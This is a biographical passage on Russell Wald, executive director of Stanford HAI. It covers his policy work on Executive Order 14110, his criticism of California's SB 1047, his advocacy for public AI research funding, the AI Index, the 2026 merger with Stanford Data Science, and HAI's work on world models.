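On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies a long set of instructions on AI. HAI, the RegLab and Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models published a tracker for the order in mid-November. Wald had just become deputy director, but the work came from the policy team he had built.

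The researchers split the order into 150 requirements and listed each in a public spreadsheet with its text, the agency responsible, the policy area and any deadline. They also sorted the requirements into those with a fixed date, those that called for continuing work, and open-ended ones.

Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) reported that the order gave lead responsibility to more than 50 federal bodies. The Executive Office of the President had 25 requirements and the Department of Commerce had 24. Hiring people with AI skills into government was the most common subject, with 21 requirements. About 72 per cent of the requirements had deadlines, nearly all of them within a year. The researchers suggested that the White House might be hurrying because a new president could revoke the order. They acknowledged that a count of requirements is a poor measure of their importance, since one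 might be a memo and another a major regulation.

The tracker was most useful for checking the government's claims. It recorded what the White House said about each requirement, what the responsible agency said, and what outsiders could confirm. In January 2024, for example, the White House announced that Commerce had carried out an instruction to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests. The researchers marked the instruction "in progress", partly because Commerce had not said which companies had to comply.

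After 90 days, Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* could confirm the completion of 11 of the 21 requirements that were due and that the White House said it had completed. After 180 days, it could confirm 49 of 69. Agencies may have finished the rest without publishing proof. HAI still considered this a clear improvement on earlier orders. In December 2022, it had published a similar review of two orders and a law from Donald Trump's first term and found their implementation weak and inconsistent.

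The researchers last updated the status of the requirements on 18 June 2024, so they never assessed the guidelines on AI safety testing that Commerce had to produce by late July, which were among the most important items in the order. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and Stanford HAI added a notice to the spreadsheet saying it would make no further updates.

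## Deputy director, then executive director, since November 2023

HAI promoted Wald, who had been running its policy work, to deputy director on 7 November 2023. According to Stanford HAI, he would also oversee its research, education, corporate programmes and administration. Elena Cryst later became director of policy and society, the part of the institute Wald had built.

Two people Wald had long worked with changed posts on the same day. Zegart, whom he had once served as special assistant at CISAC, became an associate director for three years. Associate directors are professors who help set HAI's direction. Ho left that role to become a senior fellow. HAI thanked Ho for research that had taken the NAIRR "from concept to a proposal before Congress", but mentioned Wald only as co-author of a paper, which understates his part because he also lobbied for the 2020 act.

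Wald kept up some policy work as deputy. Stanford HAI lists him as one of ten authors on a white paper published in March 2024 for the Congressional Black Caucus, a group of Black members of Congress. The paper covered where AI might deepen racial inequality and where it might benefit Black communities. In April he testified for Stanford HAI before the California legislature on SB 893, a bill about a state AI research hub.

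### Dating the second promotion

HAI does not seem to have announced when Wald became executive director, but the titles others used for him narrow down the date. The Institute of International Finance (2024), a trade association for banks and other financial firms, introduced him as deputy director on a podcast in February 2024. He had the same title in EqualAI's *Russell Wald (HAI): Innovating for the future*, a podcast episode from 30 July, and in the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), published on 16 August. The National Security Institute at George Mason University lists a 29 August Bloomberg interview among his appearances but does not give the title Bloomberg used.

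Wald was executive director by 19 November 2024, when Stanford HAI interviewed him about the CREATE AI Act. Three days later, Semafor's *A plan to democratize access to powerful AI tools* gave him that title in the article itself, as well as in HAI's listing of it. Stanford HAI's biography of him for the Singapore FinTech Festival also calls him executive director, and a search index dates a copy of that page to 24 October. He therefore probably got the post between mid-August and late October 2024.

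Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) calls Wald executive director, but he may not have held that title during the period it covers, September 2023 to August 2024. HAI published the report in February 2025 and probably used his title at that time.

### What the executive director oversees

Wald's duties changed little when he became executive director, so he had probably been doing most of the job already. According to Stanford HAI's 2024 biography of him for the Milken Institute, a think tank, he oversaw research, education, communications, administration, industry programmes and the policy hub as deputy director. The annual report lists the same duties for the executive director. Only the Singapore biography adds finance.

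In its 2024 financial year, HAI took in $39.1 million, spent $30.7 million and issued $10.4 million in research grants. Gifts and other income made up more than four-fifths of what it took in. Wald oversaw research, administration, communications and industry programmes, and the directors of those areas presumably reported to him.

HAI is vaguer about where his authority ends and the faculty director's begins. It says only that he works with the faculty leaders to shape the institute's vision and mission. The division is clearest in academic judgement. Professors review every research grant application, and the process includes an ethics review for possible harm to society before HAI releases any money. The faculty director also speaks for the research agenda. In 2026 James Landay explained which fields HAI would concentrate on and what "human-centred" should mean in practice. Wald manages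 the staff and programmes that carry out that agenda.

He also represents the institute in public more than an administrator usually would. He signed its annual letters for 2024 and 2025 alongside the co-directors. According to Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2025*, he and two of the co-directors, Li and Landay, met Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong. In February 2025 he took part in events around the AI Action Summit in Paris, and that July he helped with a course in Singapore for executives of the consulting firm Accenture.

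The Accenture course suggests how Wald's promotion made criticism of HAI's industry ties harder to answer. When critics complained about industry's presence at the 2023 boot camp, he could answer that his division took no corporate money. HAI still credits philanthropists for its policy work, but Wald now also oversees the programmes through which companies pay to work with HAI, so he can no longer say that of everything he manages.

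Stanford HAI lists Wald as a member of a research project on how media platforms that use AI contribute to addictive consumption. The project has an HAI seed grant, and Wald oversees HAI's research programmes, but professors decide who gets the grants, which reduces the potential conflict of interest.

### The merger with Stanford Data Science

On 4 May 2026 the university announced that it was merging HAI with Stanford Data Science, an initiative that ran research centres in fields such as astrophysics, neuroscience and sustainability. The combined institute kept HAI's name. HAI had already absorbed the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the university's historic centre for AI research, in 2025.

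Until then, professors Li, Etchemendy and Landay had shared the leadership of HAI. Landay is now the sole director. Etchemendy remains as a senior fellow and adviser. Li keeps the title of founding director and is also a senior fellow. She co-chairs the advisory council with John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford, and advises the current president, Jonathan Levin, on AI across the university. Emmanuel Candès, the mathematician who launched Stanford Data Science, became an associate director responsible for computing.

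Stanford HAI describes the size of the merged institute mostly by what each side brought to it. HAI had a network of more than 400 scholars and had awarded $60 million in grants since its founding. Stanford Data Science had a fellowship programme for young researchers and Marlowe, a supercomputer built around graphics processors, the chips most AI research depends on. In 2021 Etchemendy, a co-founder of HAI, had opposed building a supercomputer centre. The institute acquired Marlowe five years later, and Landay gave it as one of the reasons for the merger.

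In Stanford HAI's *Why Stanford Is Restructuring For AI’s Next Era* (2026), Landay said that AI was changing society much faster than the founders had expected, which left less time to shape it for the public good. He thought universities would have to reorganise to keep up, rather than just add a few initiatives.

The announcement does not mention Wald. That probably means little, because it was almost entirely about professors, and Landay thanked the staff of both organisations only as a group. Stanford HAI's *About* page still listed Wald as executive director in late November 2026, and he and Landay were the only people under "Leadership" apart from the advisory council's co-chairs. His job must have grown with the merger, although HAI's description of his duties has hardly changed.

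### Opposing California's AI safety bill

Wald made his sharpest public criticism of legislation in August 2024, while he was still deputy director. He was criticizing SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener that was meant to prevent AI disasters such as an attack on the power grid. The bill would have required developers of advanced models to submit their safety measures to the state and be able to turn off models under their control. The state attorney general could have sought penalties if the models caused serious harm or posed an imminent threat of it.

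On 15 August Wiener amended the bill. He removed a penalty for perjury, changed the legal standard that developers had to meet, and dropped a planned state agency for advanced models. Developers would submit their safety measures to the attorney general instead. Wald told the Los Angeles Times that he still opposed the bill. He called the changes "more about optics than substance" and said they appeased a couple of leading AI companies without addressing the concerns of universities and open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify.

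He was right about whom the amendments were for. Wiener said they took account of concerns from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. But the amendments also dropped a whole agency and a criminal penalty, which is more than optics. Wald's point about universities needs explaining, since he has argued for years that they cannot afford to train the most advanced models. The bill would have affected most academics indirectly, if companies had become less willing to release models that researchers could study. Meta, which released its Llama models that way, and other critics of the bill raised the same worry about open-source work.

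Others changed their minds after the amendments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not endorse the bill, but he wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). The bill's supporters already included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI.

The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it in September. Li then led a report for him on how to govern AI. According to The Stanford Daily's *Meet Stanford’s most influential AI figures of 2025*, the report's proposals went into SB 53, a transparency law for companies that develop the most advanced AI. HAI counted its contribution to the report among its highlights of the year, so the institute was evidently comfortable with some state regulation of these companies.

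### The case for public money

Since then, most of Wald's public statements have been about the gap between universities and companies, a subject he already knew well. In November 2024 he and Li spent a week in Washington asking legislators to pass the CREATE AI Act. He told Semafor that American companies were ahead of China on the most advanced models, but that China was putting more money into its universities and might make the next breakthrough there. "China is supplying their people with the resources. We are not," he said. Semafor gave no figures for either country. It also reported that Wald had been working on the idea behind the act for five years, which is closer to the age of HAI's campaign than to his own time on it.

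On 4 December 2024 Wald and five HAI colleagues published a brief on the gap between universities and companies in advanced AI research, with recommendations for giving universities a larger role. Kevin Klyman was the first author and Wald the last. Wald presented the argument at a campus seminar on 15 January 2025. He said that about 70 per cent of new AI PhDs went into industry and 20 per cent into universities, according to The Stanford Daily's *HAI executive director calls for reform in academia to stay competitive* (2025). Tenured professors were leaving too, which raised the question of who would train the next generation. He also thought AI research had become less transparent.

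The 70 and 20 per cent figures are close to those in the white paper he co-wrote in 2021. Either the shift towards industry had levelled off or he was using old data, so the figures are weaker evidence of a worsening problem than they seem.

The abstract for the talk, Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, adds the political argument that if companies do most of the research, they will also have the most influence over how governments regulate AI, and policymakers will lack an objective source of advice. This is probably the best part of Wald's case, because a legislator who wants to know whether a model is dangerous should be able to ask someone who does not sell it. But the argument assumes that universities are independent of the companies, several of which fund HAI.

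The strongest objection is still one that AI Now and Data & Society raised in 2021, that a public research resource would have to rent or buy from the companies it was supposed to balance. Semafor quoted AI Now's prediction that the NAIRR would "expand and entrench the power and control these companies have". Wald did not answer the objection in the article, and one of his arguments partly supports it. He said public research matters because "it is what industry builds on". That is a good reason to fund research, but it also means companies would be among the main beneficiaries. Amazon, which sells cloud computing, was one of 77 institutions that signed a letter supporting the bill that week.

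Landay and Li gave a better reply when they explained the merger. They argued that universities publish their data, software and results for anyone to use, and Landay said that nobody can judge whether an AI system is safe without knowing what is in it. Regulators, small companies and critics could then use publicly funded research just as Amazon could. Openness reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the largest companies would still be best placed to profit from the research.

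### Team science

Wald also signed two of HAI's submissions to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2025. The first, on 17 March, was about the Trump administration's plan for AI. He and six colleagues, including Ho and King, asked the government to promote open science and innovation, base its AI policy on evidence, and strengthen the position of leaders within government.

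In the second, on 26 December, Wald, Li, Landay, Etchemendy, Ho and three other Stanford scholars made a newer proposal, that the government support "team science", a different way of organising academic research that uses AI. Landay later explained that a traditional university laboratory might have five people, but he wanted teams of 20 to 30, in which professors and students would work with professional engineers, data scientists, designers and programme managers. Wald had put his name to a similar idea in the 2024 annual report, where HAI's leaders asked for a collaborative laboratory paid for by philanthropy and government.

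Large teams make sense for work that needs huge datasets and specialised software, which a few graduate students can hardly maintain. But the proposal does not fit easily with the NAIRR, which Wald and Ho had wanted to open to every principal investigator in the country. Teams of 30 are expensive, so the government could probably fund them at only a few universities, and Stanford would be an obvious candidate. HAI may well want both programmes, but they would compete for the same federal money.

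HAI's December submission went to the White House office then headed by Michael Kratsios, whom the 2024 annual report lists as a distinguished visiting fellow at HAI. Kratsios was chief technology officer in the first Trump administration. Wald said in November 2024 that HAI had worked with that administration, that it had been "quite engaged" on AI, and that some of its technology officials had shown support for a national research resource.

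### Presenting the AI Index

Wald sits on the steering committee of the AI Index, HAI's annual report of data on AI, and has become one of its main presenters. When the 2025 edition came out in April, he and Vanessa Parli, then HAI's director of research, presented its findings to a group of startup founders and investors in Manhattan. He had already spent the day answering questions from television hosts, policymakers and executives. "I certainly hope it's a wake-up call," he said, according to Upstarts Media's *What AI startup founders thought about Stanford’s 'wake-up call' report*. In July he gave a talk on the same data at a Fortune magazine conference. Fortune's *AI By The Numbers* (2025) describes the talk as covering shifts in talent, investment and regulation.

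HAI counted 440 news stories about the report's 2025 edition in its first week and more than 114,000 downloads by September. That audience gives Wald a platform few university administrators have. He also helps oversee the report while using its figures to lobby, as he did for the CREATE AI Act in 2023. He is only one member of the committee, and there is no sign that he has bent the data to suit his argument, but readers should know that he has both roles.

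He has focused mainly on China when presenting the Index. On a podcast in May 2025, he explained how China was narrowing the gap with the United States in the performance of AI models. He discussed the 2026 edition on Fox News in April 2026, under the headline that China was closing the gap. Later that month, he and Sha Sajadieh, who leads the Index, told The Washington Post that people in China are much more excited about using AI than people in the United States.

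This contrast could affect how quickly each country adopts the technology. Its cause is harder to know, because people in China may hesitate to criticise something their government promotes. In November 2026 Sajadieh published new findings from HAI's Index, which showed that public sentiment was more uneven than earlier data had suggested.

### World models

In 2026 Wald took up a newer subject, world models, which are AI systems that predict how a physical or simulated environment will change. A world model might predict, for example, what will happen to a stack of boxes when a robot pulls one out. Wald said in a Politico article of 22 April, *America Isn't Prepared For World Models*, that many policymakers and officials needed to understand the technology and its implications better. He discussed it again in a second Politico interview on 8 May, which also covered competition with China.

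On 27 July, HAI published a brief on governing world models and spatial intelligence, the ability of AI to understand and act in three-dimensional space. HAI calls the brief's policy agenda the first of its kind for the technology. Daniel Zhang is the first of its nine authors. Wald is second, higher than he has been on most of HAI's policy papers. The others include Zegart, Ho, Cryst and Li. Wald gave another interview about the brief's subject on 4 August.

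Starting early is sensible. Wald and King wrote their article on ChatGPT three months after its release, when schools were already struggling with it, and officials who learn about world models now may have more time to prepare. But Li founded World Labs, a startup that builds world models, so she has a commercial interest in the industry for which she helped write a policy agenda.
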